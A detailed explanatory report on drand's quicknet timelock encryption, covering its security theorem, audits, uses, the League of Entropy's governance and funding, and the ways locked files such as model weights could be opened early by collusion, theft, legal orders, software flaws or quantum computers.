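A drand post published at 13:41 UTC on 21 August 2025, which used quicknet's round 20,993,439, confirms the figure. Round 1 falls at the start time, so this round comes 20,993,438 three-second steps later, or 62,980,314 seconds. Adding that to the start time gives 13:41:21 UTC on the same day.

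For a file that should open at midnight UTC on 6 December 2046, the calculation is:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Opening time in Unix time | 2,427,667,200 |
| Minus quicknet's start time | 734,863,833 seconds |
| Divided by 3 | 244,954,611 steps |
| Plus 1, because the first round is number 1 | round 244,954,612 |

The division is exact here, so the round falls exactly at midnight. When there is a remainder, the sender should use the next round after the chosen moment, which comes at most three seconds later.

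The arithmetic needs no network connection, but it assumes that quicknet will keep to the same schedule. The header stores the round number, not the date, so the file can be decrypted once the operators sign round 244,954,612, whenever that is. A short outage before then would not delay decryption, because the nodes would catch up.

### What the security theorem covers

Gailly and colleagues state their security theorem for tlock as a game, the usual way to define security in cryptography. An attacker controls some of the operators and takes part in the ceremony that creates the master secret. The attacker then picks a round and two messages of equal length, and receives one of the messages, chosen at random and encrypted to that round. The attacker may ask for the signature of any other round, including later ones, and may have other ciphertexts decrypted. tlock is secure if no attacker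 with feasible computing power can guess which message was encrypted noticeably more than half the time.

This game doesn't model time. The attacker can collect signatures in any order, except the one for the chosen round, so the theorem concerns what somebody can do without that signature. It also guarantees robustness, meaning that the corrupted operators can't stop the others from signing, but it doesn't guarantee that the honest operators will still be running in 2046.

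The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The gap Diffie-Hellman assumption holds, which means that nobody can forge sH(m) from the public values, even though a pairing makes a forgery easy to detect.
- The co-bilinear Diffie-Hellman assumption holds. In tlock's terms, nobody can compute e(H(m), g₂)ˢʳ from S, U and H(m) alone. A large quantum computer would break both assumptions.
- The hash functions behave like perfectly random functions. Boneh and Franklin, whose own proof uses this "random oracle model", warn that security in the model doesn't imply security in the real world.
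- The attacker controls fewer than half the operators and chooses them at the outset.

quicknet started with 22 nodes and a threshold of 12, according to drand (2023). With 22 nodes the theorem allows for at most ten corrupted ones. An attacker with eleven would still be one short of being able to open files early but could already stop the network, since only eleven honest nodes would be left.

The last assumption is a poor fit for a twenty-year lock, because a real attacker could wait and pick targets as operators come and go, or steal a share from a member that is about to leave. The model also omits resharing, which the League will have to do many times before 2046.

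The theorem as written also doesn't cover the ceremony the League ran. The scheme in the theorem creates its master secret with a protocol by Rosario Gennaro and colleagues, whereas the League used Pedersen's simpler protocol.

Gailly and colleagues showed that decryption recovers the message. For security, they relied on existing results about threshold BLS and Boneh and Franklin's encryption, and promised a full proof in the final version of the paper. They do not seem to have published that proof. In July 2026, Protocol Labs, the company where two of the three researchers worked, still listed only their February 2023 report.

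The lack of a full proof for tlock is a limited worry because its parts have proofs of their own. Boneh and Franklin proved their encryption secure against attackers who collect private keys for other names, which in tlock are the signatures of other rounds. Their guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of keys the attacker has, and drand publishes a new one every three seconds, so there will be about 245 million by the end of 2046. This weakening comes from the method of proof and doesn't give an attacker anything to use, but a careful full proof for tlock would have to account for it.

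### Reviews of the code

Protocol Labs hired Kudelski Security to examine tlock's Go and TypeScript code, the Timevault website, which encrypts text in a browser, and some of the other software they rely on. Kudelski Security's *Audit of drand Timelock Encryption* (2023) reports one high-severity issue, five medium and three low, all of which the developers had already corrected. According to drand's *Security Assessment of our tlock scheme* (2023), none of them would have put existing encrypted data at risk.

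The developers said a locked file depends on identity-based encryption, threshold signatures, the age encryption tool, and the network that publishes the signatures. The review covered the code and checked that it matched the paper, but could not establish whether the operators would stay honest. Because of the risk from quantum computers, drand told users to expect at least five years of security, a minimum that ends well before 2046.

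Within weeks of the review, a user found a fault in drand's code while trying to check fastnet's signatures with a C++ program. Romailler (2023), in *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet*, explains that the code used the same label for hashing into G₁ as for hashing into G₂, although the draft standard called for different ones. The drand team's own TypeScript software and two independent Rust programs had all accepted the signatures. Another team, which was building its own timelock, reported the mismatch soon afterwards. Romailler says that it wasn't a security problem for drand, but it led the League to replace the whole network, so the May 2023 review predates the network on which tlock now runs.

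A separate version in Rust, written by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare, can read and write the same files. According to its documentation, docs.rs' *tlock_age*, the software is unaudited and people use it at their own discretion. For a file that has to open in twenty years, independent implementations in three languages are still useful, since at least one may be easy to run or rewrite by then.

### What people lock today

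The best-documented user of tlock in 2025 and 2026 is Bittensor, a blockchain network on which participants called miners compete to supply digital services. Other participants, called validators, score the miners, and the scores decide how much each miner earns. Bittensor calls these scores "weights", but they are unrelated to the weights of an AI model.

Bittensor validators used to be able to copy one another's published scores instead of doing the work. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* describes the fix, which is to lock each validator's scores to a future quicknet round so that they are out of date by the time anyone can copy them. The blockchain opens the scores automatically when the round signature appears. An earlier version asked validators to reveal their own scores, and some could wait to see everyone else's before deciding whether to reveal theirs. With tlock, validators can't withhold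 their scores, because anyone with the signature can open them.

By default, these locks last one scoring period, or about 72 minutes. Bittensor's *commit_reveal_period* gives an upper limit of 100 periods, which is five days at the default length. Bittensor also offers the same tool for users' own data. The examples in its *Timelock* run from 30 seconds to two days, and the suggested uses include sealed auction bids and embargoed announcements. An author who keeps the file or the keys can still read the data early, although Bittensor tells users that nobody can, including the author.

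The other recent examples come from drand's own developers and include less detail about use. In March 2025 they published instructions for a sealed-bid auction on a blockchain. In June 2025 Randamu (2025), the company that now maintains drand, announced that it had made timelock encryption available to programs on the Filecoin storage network, with a grant from the Filecoin Foundation. The announcement lists no users or lock lengths. It also covers "conditional encryption", which opens data when an event happens. Gailly and colleagues had sketched how that could work: a threshold network signs a statement such as "the pool holds more than 999 tokens" once it becomes true, and the signature opens whatever people have encrypted to that statement. drand itself signs only the numbers of its rounds.

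Kudelski Security is one of the few outside parties known to have used timelock encryption on real information. During the review, its staff found an unrelated bug in the Go programming language and used Timevault to disclose it.

drand's developers have also suggested uses that would need much longer locks. One is a dead man's switch, in which someone locks the key to their bitcoin until a future date and gives the locked copy to their heirs. If the owner is still alive as the date approaches, they move the money to a new key, so the old one is worthless when it opens. Because locking happens on the user's own computer, nobody can count such files, and some may already be waiting for rounds in the 2030s. Among the uses with published lengths, though, the longest possible lock is Bittensor's five days, and a file locked today until December 2046 would have to stay shut more than a thousand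 times as long.

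## Who runs the drand nodes, and who pays for them?

A file locked until December 2046 will open on time only if enough organisations are still running drand nodes then. These organisations form the League of Entropy, which drand's documentation calls a "voluntary consortium". The League has kept a network running since 2019, but the company that maintained its software closed in February 2026. The only known funding for 2026 comes from one user, the Filecoin storage network.

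### From a side project to a public service

Nicolas Gailly started drand as a doctoral student in Bryan Ford's laboratory at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Gailly later joined Protocol Labs, the company behind Filecoin, and recalled in its *Announcing the League of Entropy Mainnet Upgrade* that drand "started as a fun project to implement and play with".

Cloudflare's *League of Entropy* introduced the consortium on 17 June 2019. Its founders were Cloudflare, EPFL, Protocol Labs, the University of Chile and Kudelski Security. Two EPFL researchers also took part as individuals. Each founder supplied randomness from its own source. Cloudflare filmed a wall of lava lamps, and the University of Chile combined earthquake readings with a radio stream and Twitter posts. These sources matter little to a timelock, because they can affect only the creation of keys and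 shares.

The first network, a beta version, published a value every minute. On 21 July 2020 the members held a new key ceremony for a production network, which League of Entropy (2020) announced on 10 August. The League had 14 members by then, including the Ethereum Foundation, University College London and several blockchain companies.

Filecoin was the production network's first user. Its storage providers, who rent out disk space, take turns adding blocks to a blockchain, and drand's random values determine whose turn it is.

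### How many members, and how many nodes?

The League's published membership figures conflict. In July 2026, drand's *Join us as a partner!* gave 15 organisations. In May 2026, Cloudflare's *League of Entropy* named 18. In November 2025, the League's own website claimed "over twenty" and its directory listed 24. drand's earlier counts were 17, in an announcement of Automata Network, a blockchain company, that appears alongside *fastnet sunsetting dates are set*, and 16, on its website about a year later.

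| Date | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 14 members | League of Entropy |
| February 2023 | 23 nodes, threshold 13 | Gailly and colleagues |
| March 2023 | 17 members | drand |
| August 2023 | 22 nodes on quicknet, threshold 12 | drand's launch settings |
| April 2024 | 16 members | drand |
| November 2025 | "over twenty" members, 24 directory entries | League of Entropy |
| May 2026 | 18 members | Cloudflare |
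| July 2026 | 15 members | drand |

Cloudflare's list is probably out of date, since it includes nobody who joined after Automata in March 2023. The League's directory is broader than a list of current signers because it covers organisations that host nodes or relays on at least one League network, and relays hold no share of the master secret. drand separates members on the main networks from those on the testnet, who are still proving themselves, and from alumni who have left.

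That makes 15 the best available figure for the number of organisations that sign rounds, although it is surprisingly low. drand's *About* lists three members that joined between July 2024 and March 2025: Tangle Network, the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts, and the cryptography organisation ZKV. Randamu (2025) announced a fourth in July 2025, the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona. Either most of these four were still on the testnet in July 2026 or several older members had left.

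The League of Entropy's directory lists node addresses for some members. EPFL's page has one, as does the page for the QRL Foundation, which supports a blockchain designed to resist quantum computers. The QRL Foundation's address begins with "mainnet". The page for Randamu, the company that maintained drand, has no address. An address shows that the League had a node on record, but the node may no longer be working.

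There can also be more nodes than members. Kudelski Security said in 2020 that it was providing three sources of randomness, and *Observing Randomness* (Camou, 2022) mentions several nodes belonging to Protocol Labs. The threshold is a number of nodes, so it can overstate how many organisations would have to cooperate. If all 17 members of 2023 ran at least one of quicknet's 22 nodes, five nodes were left over. As few as seven organisations could then have held the twelve nodes needed to open files early, and as few as six could have held the eleven needed to stop the network. If some members ran no node, these numbers could have been lower still.

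The three recent lists do not include the current number of nodes or the threshold. drand's threshold must be more than half the nodes, so if 15 members ran one node each, at least eight would have to sign.

### Could one or two countries reach the threshold?

The League of Entropy's directory gives a location for each of its 24 entries. Six list only the United States, six list only Switzerland, and three list only China. Two more list the United States along with other countries. Singapore, Germany, South Africa, Portugal, the United Kingdom, Chile and France have one entry each.

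If each entry ran one node and the League set the lowest permitted threshold, 13, the United States would have at most eight nodes, too few to reach the threshold alone. The United States and Switzerland together would have 12 to 14, depending on how one counts the two international entries, so they might be able to open files early. They could stop the network in any case, because that takes only 12 nodes. The United States and China together would have at most 11, too few to open files early or stop the network.

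One of the Swiss entries belonged to Randamu. Without it, the lowest threshold would fall to 12, and the United States and Switzerland would have between 11 and 13 nodes, so whether they reach the threshold depends on one or two nodes. The real distribution may be more concentrated than the directory suggests, because the two members known to have run several nodes are Kudelski Security, a Swiss firm, and Protocol Labs, an American one.

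A member's share may also be stored outside the member's own country. The League of Entropy lists the hosting region of the QRL Foundation's node as "EU-West-2", Amazon's name for its London data centres. An American company would therefore have physical control of a machine that the directory lists as British. If other members rent servers from the big American cloud companies, the United States has more influence over the network than its eight entries suggest.

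The directory is somewhat reassuring for a company and the researchers it has promised model weights, because no single government could open the file by ordering its own residents to hand over their shares. This distribution of shares offers less protection against two governments that cooperate closely.

### Joining and voting

During the 2019 beta, organisations and individuals could ask to add a server. By January 2021, according to drand's *QRL joins The League of Entropy* (2021), the League evaluated, voted on and admitted new members every quarter. Applicants now fill in a form or send an email, and must have experience running critical infrastructure. They then run a testnet node until the League is satisfied that they can move to the main networks.

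New League members sometimes already have ties to the project. League of Entropy (2025) quotes ZKV's head of systems security, Philipp Jovanovic, who helped develop drand and was one of the two EPFL researchers who took part as individuals in 2019. This makes the League's 15 members less independent than their number might suggest, though it doesn't make ZKV less honest.

A newcomer to a main network receives its share at the next resharing. Camou explains that the organisers first send everyone a list of the nodes' internet addresses so that members can open their firewalls to one another. In 2022 resharings usually took place every quarter, even if nobody was joining or leaving, but the League had to postpone some.

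When the League launched the production network, it announced a new model of collaborative governance. Protocol Labs described this as rules and procedures that would keep any single organisation from controlling the network, but its announcement included no voting rules. Members have decided some questions in a Slack channel. When Randamu took over the drand team's work from Protocol Labs, Romailler, McClurg and colleagues wrote in *Announcing Randamu!* that they would put the arrangement to a vote there. The League also voted to close fastnet.

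The resharing ceremony gives operators a second, more binding vote. Because a handover needs a threshold of the old group, members who object to a new list of operators or a new threshold can block it by staying out. (The flaw in version 2 of the software undermined this protection until February 2025.)

People who have locked files get no vote in either process, and the League couldn't consult them because it doesn't know who they are.

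### What operators promise

Running a node is cheap. drand's operator guide recommends a machine comparable to one of Amazon's smallest rented servers, with 8 gigabytes of memory, 32 gigabytes of storage and a connection of one megabit per second. A public relay needs far more bandwidth, but an organisation can run a node without running a relay.

The guide is mostly about security and reliability. It advises operators to keep the node off the public internet, accept connections only from other members, encrypt its disks, and store login keys on a physical device with a PIN. It says operators should have staff whom other members can reach, and should tell those members immediately if an attacker gets in. It also tells operators not to distribute their values through another member's delivery network, such as Cloudflare's, so that drand doesn't depend too heavily on one member.

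drand's guide advises operators to back up their key folders before network events so they don't lose a share during a ceremony. Operators also have to delete their old shares after a resharing, but the guide doesn't mention deleting the backups. Old shares left in those backups could work against people who lock files.

These are all guidelines. drand and the League mention no contract, deposit that a dishonest operator would lose, or penalty for leaving in the guide or in their invitations to new members. Members may have private agreements with one another, but someone locking a file can't rely on terms they can't read. As far as the public record shows, no operator has promised that person that it will keep signing until 2046, give notice before leaving, or pay compensation if a file opens early.

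Tim May's escrow agents of 1993 would have earned fees, but League members have other reasons to take part. The Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya expects benefits for its research and teaching, according to Randamu, and several blockchain companies need the random values for their own business. Members' reputations would also suffer if they helped to break the network. These motives have been enough for seven years of signing, but most of them depend on the members' interest in randomness, which a new network would serve as well as quicknet does. Someone with a locked file, however, depends on the survival of quicknet's own master secret.

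### The company that maintained drand

Protocol Labs led the work on drand for the League's first four years. In 2023, while splitting into a network of independent companies, it turned the drand team into one of them, Randamu. Romailler and colleagues told League members to expect little change. Randamu would develop the software, coordinate the League and look after Protocol Labs' nodes, while building commercial products on the same kind of cryptography.

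Randamu's main known investment also came from Protocol Labs, whose venture arm led a $3.3 million funding round announced in November 2024 (Randamu, 2024). In May 2025, Randamu set up the Threshold Association, a Swiss non-profit that would take on a wider role than the League (Randamu, 2025). It planned operator councils to certify the reliability and security of nodes, and a digital token, $DCIPHER, to reward operators for running them securely and honestly. The token could have given operators the financial incentive that the League lacks.

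According to a notice on its code repository, Randamu closed in February 2026 because it couldn't raise the money to continue. That was fifteen months after it announced the funding round, too soon to show whether the plan would work. An administrator archived the company's repositories on 20 July. In the notice, Randamu directed people to drand's website but did not say who would take over the Protocol Labs nodes.

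The Threshold Association's *Advancing Threshold Cryptography* now describes the association as operating the League and maintaining drand. Watson (2026), Randamu's former chief executive, lists stewardship of the League and drand among his duties as an adviser at Protocol Labs. Responsibility has therefore passed to an association that Randamu founded and to former Randamu staff, with Protocol Labs still indirectly involved.

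The network survived the closure because every member holds its own share, so the operators could keep signing without the company that wrote their software. If an ordinary escrow company had closed in the same way, its customers would have had to track down their keys. Maintenance is more fragile. McClurg wrote in March 2025 that the team considered drand feature complete but still hoped to find money for security audits, and had been unable to set up a fund to reward people who report bugs.

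### Why Filecoin pays

In March 2026, a month after Randamu closed, *Filecoin ProPGF Batch 2 (General Track)* (Rekhan and Daniels, 2026) announced a $120,000 grant to the "Drand Team". In August, Filecoin (2026) announced another $31,000 for running relays and holding quarterly resharings through December, still naming Randamu as the recipient. Both grants came through a Protocol Labs fund for shared Filecoin infrastructure.

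If the second grant added to the first, the total for 2026 was $151,000, which might pay for one experienced engineer. The money covers the relays and the ceremonies. According to Karma, a website that tracks the grants, it also covers an on-call rota. For comparison, the March round also gave $504,000 to a single alternative version of Filecoin's node software. The August committee said it had separated maintenance from research and picked out the critical parts of larger requests, which may explain why drand's second grant was so much smaller.

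Filecoin has a strong reason to keep paying, because each block needs a fresh random value to choose who produces it, and an interruption in the beacon threatens the whole blockchain. The August committee classed randomness as "essential", its category for functions that must always have at least one healthy implementation. This helps people with locked files, because a large organisation notices within minutes if the signatures stop and has a financial interest in restarting them.

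Filecoin needs a source of randomness, but the committee's standard doesn't require that source to be quicknet. If the operators lost quicknet's master secret, Filecoin could switch to a replacement network after a software update, but the locked files could not be decrypted. Filecoin might also build its own beacon, find a cheaper one, or shrink until it can no longer afford the grants.

Two League members, ChainSafe and the Chinese storage company StorSwift, also earn money from Filecoin work. In March 2026 ChainSafe received $642,000 across two grants, StorSwift received $78,000 and drand received $120,000. If Filecoin stopped paying, the League could lose its maintenance budget and some of its operators at about the same time.

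The remaining members could keep signing, since a node costs so little, and Bittensor would still need quicknet for its short locks. But they would have to fix the software and organise ceremonies without pay, or find another sponsor. Filecoin's two grants run only until the end of December 2026. The August grant round was the last in its current form. Filecoin plans to replace it with separate programmes, including one for core infrastructure, and drand's maintainers would have to apply again.

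## Could the lock be opened early?

Quicknet's operators can open locked files early if enough of them cooperate to meet the threshold. Under the network's original settings, the operators of any 12 of the 22 nodes could sign a single future round, which would open only the files locked to that round. They could also pool their shares to recover the master secret, which would open every file locked with quicknet.

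### One round or all of them

Suppose a company has locked its model weights to round 244,954,612, which falls at midnight on 6 December 2046, and twelve operators want to unlock them now. They can compute the round's message today and sign it together, just as they sign the current round every three seconds. This produces the signature that quicknet would have published in 2046, which opens every file locked to that round. Nobody can derive the master secret from that signature, so files locked to the next round, three seconds later, stay locked.

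The operators can also open a single file without producing the round signature. To open a file, the reader needs the value e(σ, U), where U is part of that file's own locked key. Each operator can pair its partial signature with U and hand over only the result. In the toy network, the file had U = 4g₂, and operators 1 and 3 would make the partial signatures 10H(m) and 5H(m). The pairings give exponents of 40 and 20, which are 7 and 9 modulo 11. With the usual weights of 7 and 5, these combine to 7 × 7 + 5 × 9 = 94, which is 6 modulo 11, the exponent the reader needed.

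Recovering the master secret takes less skill and does far more damage. Twelve operators send their 32-byte shares to one person, who computes the weighted sum. Anyone who has the result can sign any round alone and open every file locked to quicknet, including files locked in the future. As drand points out, the attacker could predict the network's random values but not change them. This slightly limits the harm to a lottery but doesn't protect locked files.

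The League couldn't undo such a leak. Resharing keeps the same master secret, so the League would have to start a new network with a new key. Copies of files locked under the old key would remain readable.

Colluding operators who don't trust one another would exchange partial signatures rather than pool their shares, because anyone who receives a full set of shares no longer needs the others. This makes early signing, the narrower breach, more likely, at least among willing colluders.

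### Why nobody would notice

Neither method would disrupt quicknet or change the signatures it publishes every three seconds. The operators could do the arithmetic with a short program on an offline computer. They would need a private way to exchange a few dozen bytes each. No public ledger records how an operator uses its share.

If somebody published the 2046 signature early, anyone could check it against quicknet's public key and conclude that somebody had misused a threshold of shares or the master secret. The signature wouldn't reveal who was responsible, because any twelve shares produce the same one.

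*Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow* (Mangipudi, Lu and Kate, 2021) warns of "premature, selective, and undetectable unlocking" by the agents who hold the shares. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) notes that the person who shared the secret can't detect collusion among the shareholders without listening in on them, let alone prove it to a judge.

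Gailly and colleagues reported that the League's production network had been up 100% of the time since August 2020. That is a good reason to expect the operators to keep signing, but it is not evidence that they have kept files locked, because a threshold of them could have been reading locked files since the first day without affecting uptime.

Tim May's idea of planting test messages could provide a partial alarm. Someone could timelock the private key for a small amount of bitcoin until a distant quicknet round, publish the encrypted key, and watch whether the coins move early. Early movement would show that something was wrong with the lock or with how the owner stored the original key. The absence of early movement would prove little, because a coalition that wanted one valuable file wouldn't reveal itself by taking a small sum.

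### What resharing protects against

Resharing protects against a thief who gathers shares slowly. Suppose a thief breaks into one operator's machine each month and copies the share. If the shares never changed, the thief would have the twelve needed to recover the secret after a year. With a resharing every quarter, the thief gets only three shares from each set, and shares from different sets don't combine. The thief would have to copy shares from twelve operators in the same quarter. drand recommends frequent resharing for this reason, even when the operators stay the same.

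For this to work, the operators also have to remove the thief's access to their machines. According to drand, an attacker who controls a node has its long-term private key, which identifies the node to the others. With that key, the thief may be able to read or collect the node's new share at the next ceremony. An operator who discovers a break-in should therefore replace the long-term key as well as clean the machine.

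drand describes a stolen share as invalid after a resharing. This is true for signing in the network, because the new group rejects partial signatures made with old shares. But someone opening files in private doesn't need the group to accept anything. As in the toy network, a threshold of retired shares still yields the same master secret.

Each resharing therefore leaves behind another complete set of shares that can open the same lock, unless enough operators delete their old ones. If the League holds four ceremonies a year until December 2046, there will be 80 retired sets. For each set of 22 shares with a threshold of 12, operators must delete at least 11, so that the remaining shares are one short of the threshold or fewer.

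An operator can show that it has a share by signing with it, but no one can check whether it has deleted every copy. The operator itself may not know, since a copy might survive in a backup made before the ceremony, in a hosting company's snapshot of the server, or on a disk that somebody has sold.

Former members are a particular concern because they have less to lose by cheating than current members, who risk their place in the League. If a former member has gone bankrupt, its old disks may now belong to a buyer who knows nothing about drand.

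Resharing to a larger group with a higher threshold, as drand suggests, makes later thefts harder but doesn't make the retired sets of shares safer. If the League moved from 12 of 22 to 16 of 30, twelve shares from the old set would still be enough to recover the master secret. No later ceremony helps if someone has already recovered it.

### Theft and court orders

The twelve shares could come from different sources. For example, three operators might collude, a hacker might steal four more shares, and another five operators might hand theirs over under a court order. The lock therefore depends on the members' security and legal position as well as their honesty.

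Many operators rent servers, so a hosting company or someone who breaks into it might get several shares at once. Gailly and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no provider hosted more than 30% of the League's nodes, which means at most six of the 23. Two providers could have hosted at most twelve nodes, one short of the threshold of 13 at the time, but three could have exceeded it. The League doesn't seem to have published newer figures.

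Shared software is probably a bigger weakness than shared hosting. A thief who found a serious hole in the drand program, or slipped malicious code into an update, could attack every operator running it, however different the organisations are. According to McClurg, in 2025 a developer at StorSwift, a League member, was writing an alternative version of drand in Rust. If several operators ran it, a single bug would be less likely to expose a threshold of shares.

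Governments could also use legal orders, because every operator is an ordinary organisation that has to obey local law. No single country appears to have enough League members to reach the threshold, although the United States and Switzerland together might. A government could order each operator to pair its partial signature with the U from one particular file, rather than hand over its whole share. This would open that file and affect nobody else. A judge might approve such a narrow request more readily, and an operator might find it harder to refuse. Some legal orders also forbid the recipient to mention them.

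drand's security model covers hacked and offline nodes but doesn't discuss court orders. An operator who was determined not to comply could destroy its share, but if too many did this, the files would never open.

### Flaws in the software and the key ceremonies

From June 2024 to February 2025, the resharing flaw in version 2 of the drand software could have let a single operator recover the master secret. McClurg calls it "a full group private key recovery attack".

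The flaw arose because version 2 combined the commands that operators give to their own nodes with the messages that nodes send each other during a ceremony. Nodes couldn't reach each other on a local port, so the developers ran the combined service on the port open to all members to get their tests to pass. As a result, each node accepted commands from other members. McClurg says reviewers missed the overall effect of the change because the rewrite gave them about 70,000 lines of code to read. The fix separated the two services again.

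McClurg argues that nobody exploited the flaw, since the other members would have noticed. The argument is strong, but the post-mortem doesn't mention a search of the nodes' logs to confirm it. The flaw still matters to anyone locking a file today because quicknet has the same public key as before the fix. If someone had recovered its master secret in 2024, they could still use it in 2046.

Earlier weaknesses affected the ceremony that creates a master secret. Baird explains in *Rogue Key Attack on Gennaro et al. DKG* that the attack in which a dealer cancels out everyone else's contribution was first seen in drand. The cheating dealer can't compute correct shares for everyone, so accomplices falsely report that their shares passed the check.

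The League's low threshold makes the attack pointless on quicknet, because it would take twelve dishonest nodes, which could recover the secret anyway. Baird suggests another defence, in which everyone first publishes a hash of their commitments, so that nobody can choose theirs after seeing the others.

This attack seems to apply only when a group creates a new secret. In a resharing, each dealer's first commitment has to match its existing public share, so a dishonest dealer can't choose a value that helps the attack. Any risk to quicknet from this attack would therefore come from its founding ceremony in 2023, and nobody can now prove that fewer than twelve of the nodes were dishonest then.

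A different flaw would keep the lock from opening. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* reports that, in ten programs that used Pedersen's method, one participant could secretly raise the threshold. drand wasn't one of the ten. The participant does this by dealing shares from a polynomial of too high a degree. Suppose operator 2 of the toy network had used 4 + 5x + x² instead of 4 + 5x. The combined polynomial would be 7 + 3x + x², operators 1 and 3 would hold the shares 0 and 3, and their weighted sum would be 7 × 0 + 5 × 3 = 15, or 4 modulo 11. The secret would still be 7, but two operators could no longer recover it.

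The other operators can catch this by counting the dealer's published commitments, because the extra term needs an extra commitment. Trail of Bits warned that the same trick could destroy an existing key during some kinds of resharing, although it found no resharing software with the flaw. Lowering the threshold would require the highest coefficients to add up to zero, which has a negligible chance of happening even if some participants are malicious.

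drand has also acknowledged a gap in its own ceremony. Pedersen's method assumes that a message sent to all the nodes reaches them in identical form, but drand's software doesn't strictly guarantee this. An attacker could send different values to different nodes and split the group into halves with different public keys. The halves would notice as soon as they compared keys or tried to sign, so this is a way to disrupt a ceremony, and it wouldn't open any files.

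### Can anyone deter collusion?

The League's main defence is to choose operators that are unlikely to conspire. In 2023 they included companies, universities and foundations, with at least one node in each of the United States, South America, Europe and Asia. A bribe or threat that works on a blockchain company may not work on a university, and any of the twelve operators a conspirator approaches could go public. Concern for their reputations also discourages operators from cheating, but only if they expect to get caught.

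Cryptographers have tried to improve the odds of catching them. In traceable secret sharing, the shares contain information that can identify who leaked them. *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications* (2025) credits the idea to Goyal, Song and Srinivasan in 2021. It also describes how to make several existing schemes traceable, including Feldman's, which drand's ceremony relies on, as long as most shareholders are honest. *Traceable Verifiable Random Functions* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2025) studies a case closer to drand, in which some members of a randomness beacon use their shares to build and sell a program that predicts the beacon's values. An investigator who obtains the program can work out who made it by feeding it inputs and examining the answers.

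Tracing would make it riskier to sell access to quicknet's future rounds, but it needs a leaked program to examine, and twelve operators who opened a single file for themselves would leave no such program. The League also couldn't simply add Boneh and colleagues' method to quicknet, because the method uses Paillier encryption, an older public-key system, and wouldn't produce the BLS signatures that tlock uses as keys.

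Another approach encourages colluders to betray each other. In Dziembowski and colleagues' scheme, recovering the secret takes a huge number of hash calculations. One computer can do them quickly, but the researchers assume that a group of computers can't do them jointly while hiding the inputs from one another. Any illegal recovery therefore gives at least one colluder evidence against another. That colluder can send the evidence to a program on a blockchain, which confiscates the other's deposit. The scheme also protects honest shareholders from false accusations. Among other uses, the researchers suggest releasing documents after an embargo.

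The scheme doesn't help if one party controls a threshold of shares, because there is nobody to inform on it. It therefore doesn't cover a hacker who steals twelve shares, and probably doesn't cover a government that compels twelve operators. The deposits also have to stay in place for much longer than the secret, so a file locked for twenty years would tie up operators' money for several decades. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) have since extended the idea to colluders who use a trusted third party, and reduced the work for honest shareholders.

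*Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, by Gong, Kate and colleagues, avoids assumptions about how colluders communicate. In its simplest mechanism, the first person to prove knowledge of the secret wins a reward, and everyone else pays a penalty. Each colluder knows that a faster partner may report first, so joining is no longer worth the risk. But the mechanism also punishes innocent shareholders, because the members of an ordinary threshold scheme are interchangeable and the proof doesn't show who took part.

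Gong and colleagues' fix is to let only certain groups recover the secret. With seven shareholders, they choose seven groups of three such that any two people belong to exactly one group. If two colluders come forward, the third can therefore be identified. This makes recovery less reliable, because three absences can be enough to block it, compared with five in an ordinary three-of-seven scheme. The deterrent in this small example also works only if every participant responds to money. For a timelock, such a design would make early opening less likely but increase the chance that the file never opens.

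*Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) applies whistleblowing to randomness beacons. According to the summary published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025), it also studies "smart collusion", a way of colluding modelled on blockchain smart contracts, which means conspirators can use the same kind of tools as the people trying to catch them.

drand already has one useful ingredient for such a system, because anybody, including a program on a blockchain, can check a signature on a future round. Someone could offer a reward for the first valid one. A whistleblower who had the master secret could sign a round centuries away, which would prove the breach without opening anyone's file. One who had helped to sign only the 2046 round would have to publish that signature, and so release everything locked to it. Operators might also collude just to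 win the prize, unless they stood to lose more in deposits.

As far as the public record shows, the League uses none of these methods. Its operators limit connections to one another's addresses, reshare regularly and vet new members, but these measures would not detect collusion among them.

### Opening the lock without any operators

A large enough quantum computer could open the lock early without the operators' cooperation. It could work out the master secret from quicknet's public key, using an efficient method that the mathematician Peter Shor found in 1994. Gailly and colleagues say such a machine would "completely compromise all encrypted data". Its owner would run the calculation once and could then use an ordinary laptop to open every file.

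Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, call a one-off attack on a system's fixed public values an "on-setup" attack. To steal a bitcoin payment in transit, a quantum computer has to find the key within minutes. Someone attacking quicknet could take months, because its public key doesn't change and the locked files will still be there. Resharing and deleting old shares wouldn't prevent this attack.

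Babbush and colleagues calculated that breaking secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that protects bitcoin, would take either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is a reliable unit of quantum memory built from many error-prone physical qubits, and Toffoli gates are the basic operations that need the most resources. The attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits on a superconducting machine, compared with 9 million in an earlier estimate for a photonic design. The researchers withheld their circuits to avoid helping attackers, but published a cryptographic proof that they have them.

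Other groups have since described smaller or slower machines. IonQ has modelled an attack on a 256-bit curve, and so has the French start-up Alice & Bob, which published *Our estimate for factoring RSA-2048 with cat qubits* (2026). Its "cat qubits" are designed to suppress one of the two main types of error. InternetUA's *Вчені оцінили злом криптографії біткоїна квантовим компʼютером в 62 хвилини* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the start-up's figures for bitcoin's curve.

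| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time to find one key |
|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
| Alice & Bob | about 29,600 | 62 minutes |
| IonQ | 20,000 | under 26 days |

The lowest qubit estimate comes from *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026). The algorithms are also still improving. In October 2026, Ivezic's *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* described an 893-qubit circuit for adding two points on the secp256k1 curve, the step that takes most of the computation. The circuit stays within Babbush and colleagues' gate limit.

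The smaller machines rely on hardware that doesn't exist yet. Alice & Bob's estimate assumes that one kind of error is so rare that a qubit would hold its state for about a hundred years. If the qubits held it for only an hour, the company's estimate for breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would rise from about 22,600 qubits to 45,000. Babbush and colleagues assume error rates similar to those of Google's existing chips, so their machine is bigger but its design is better understood.

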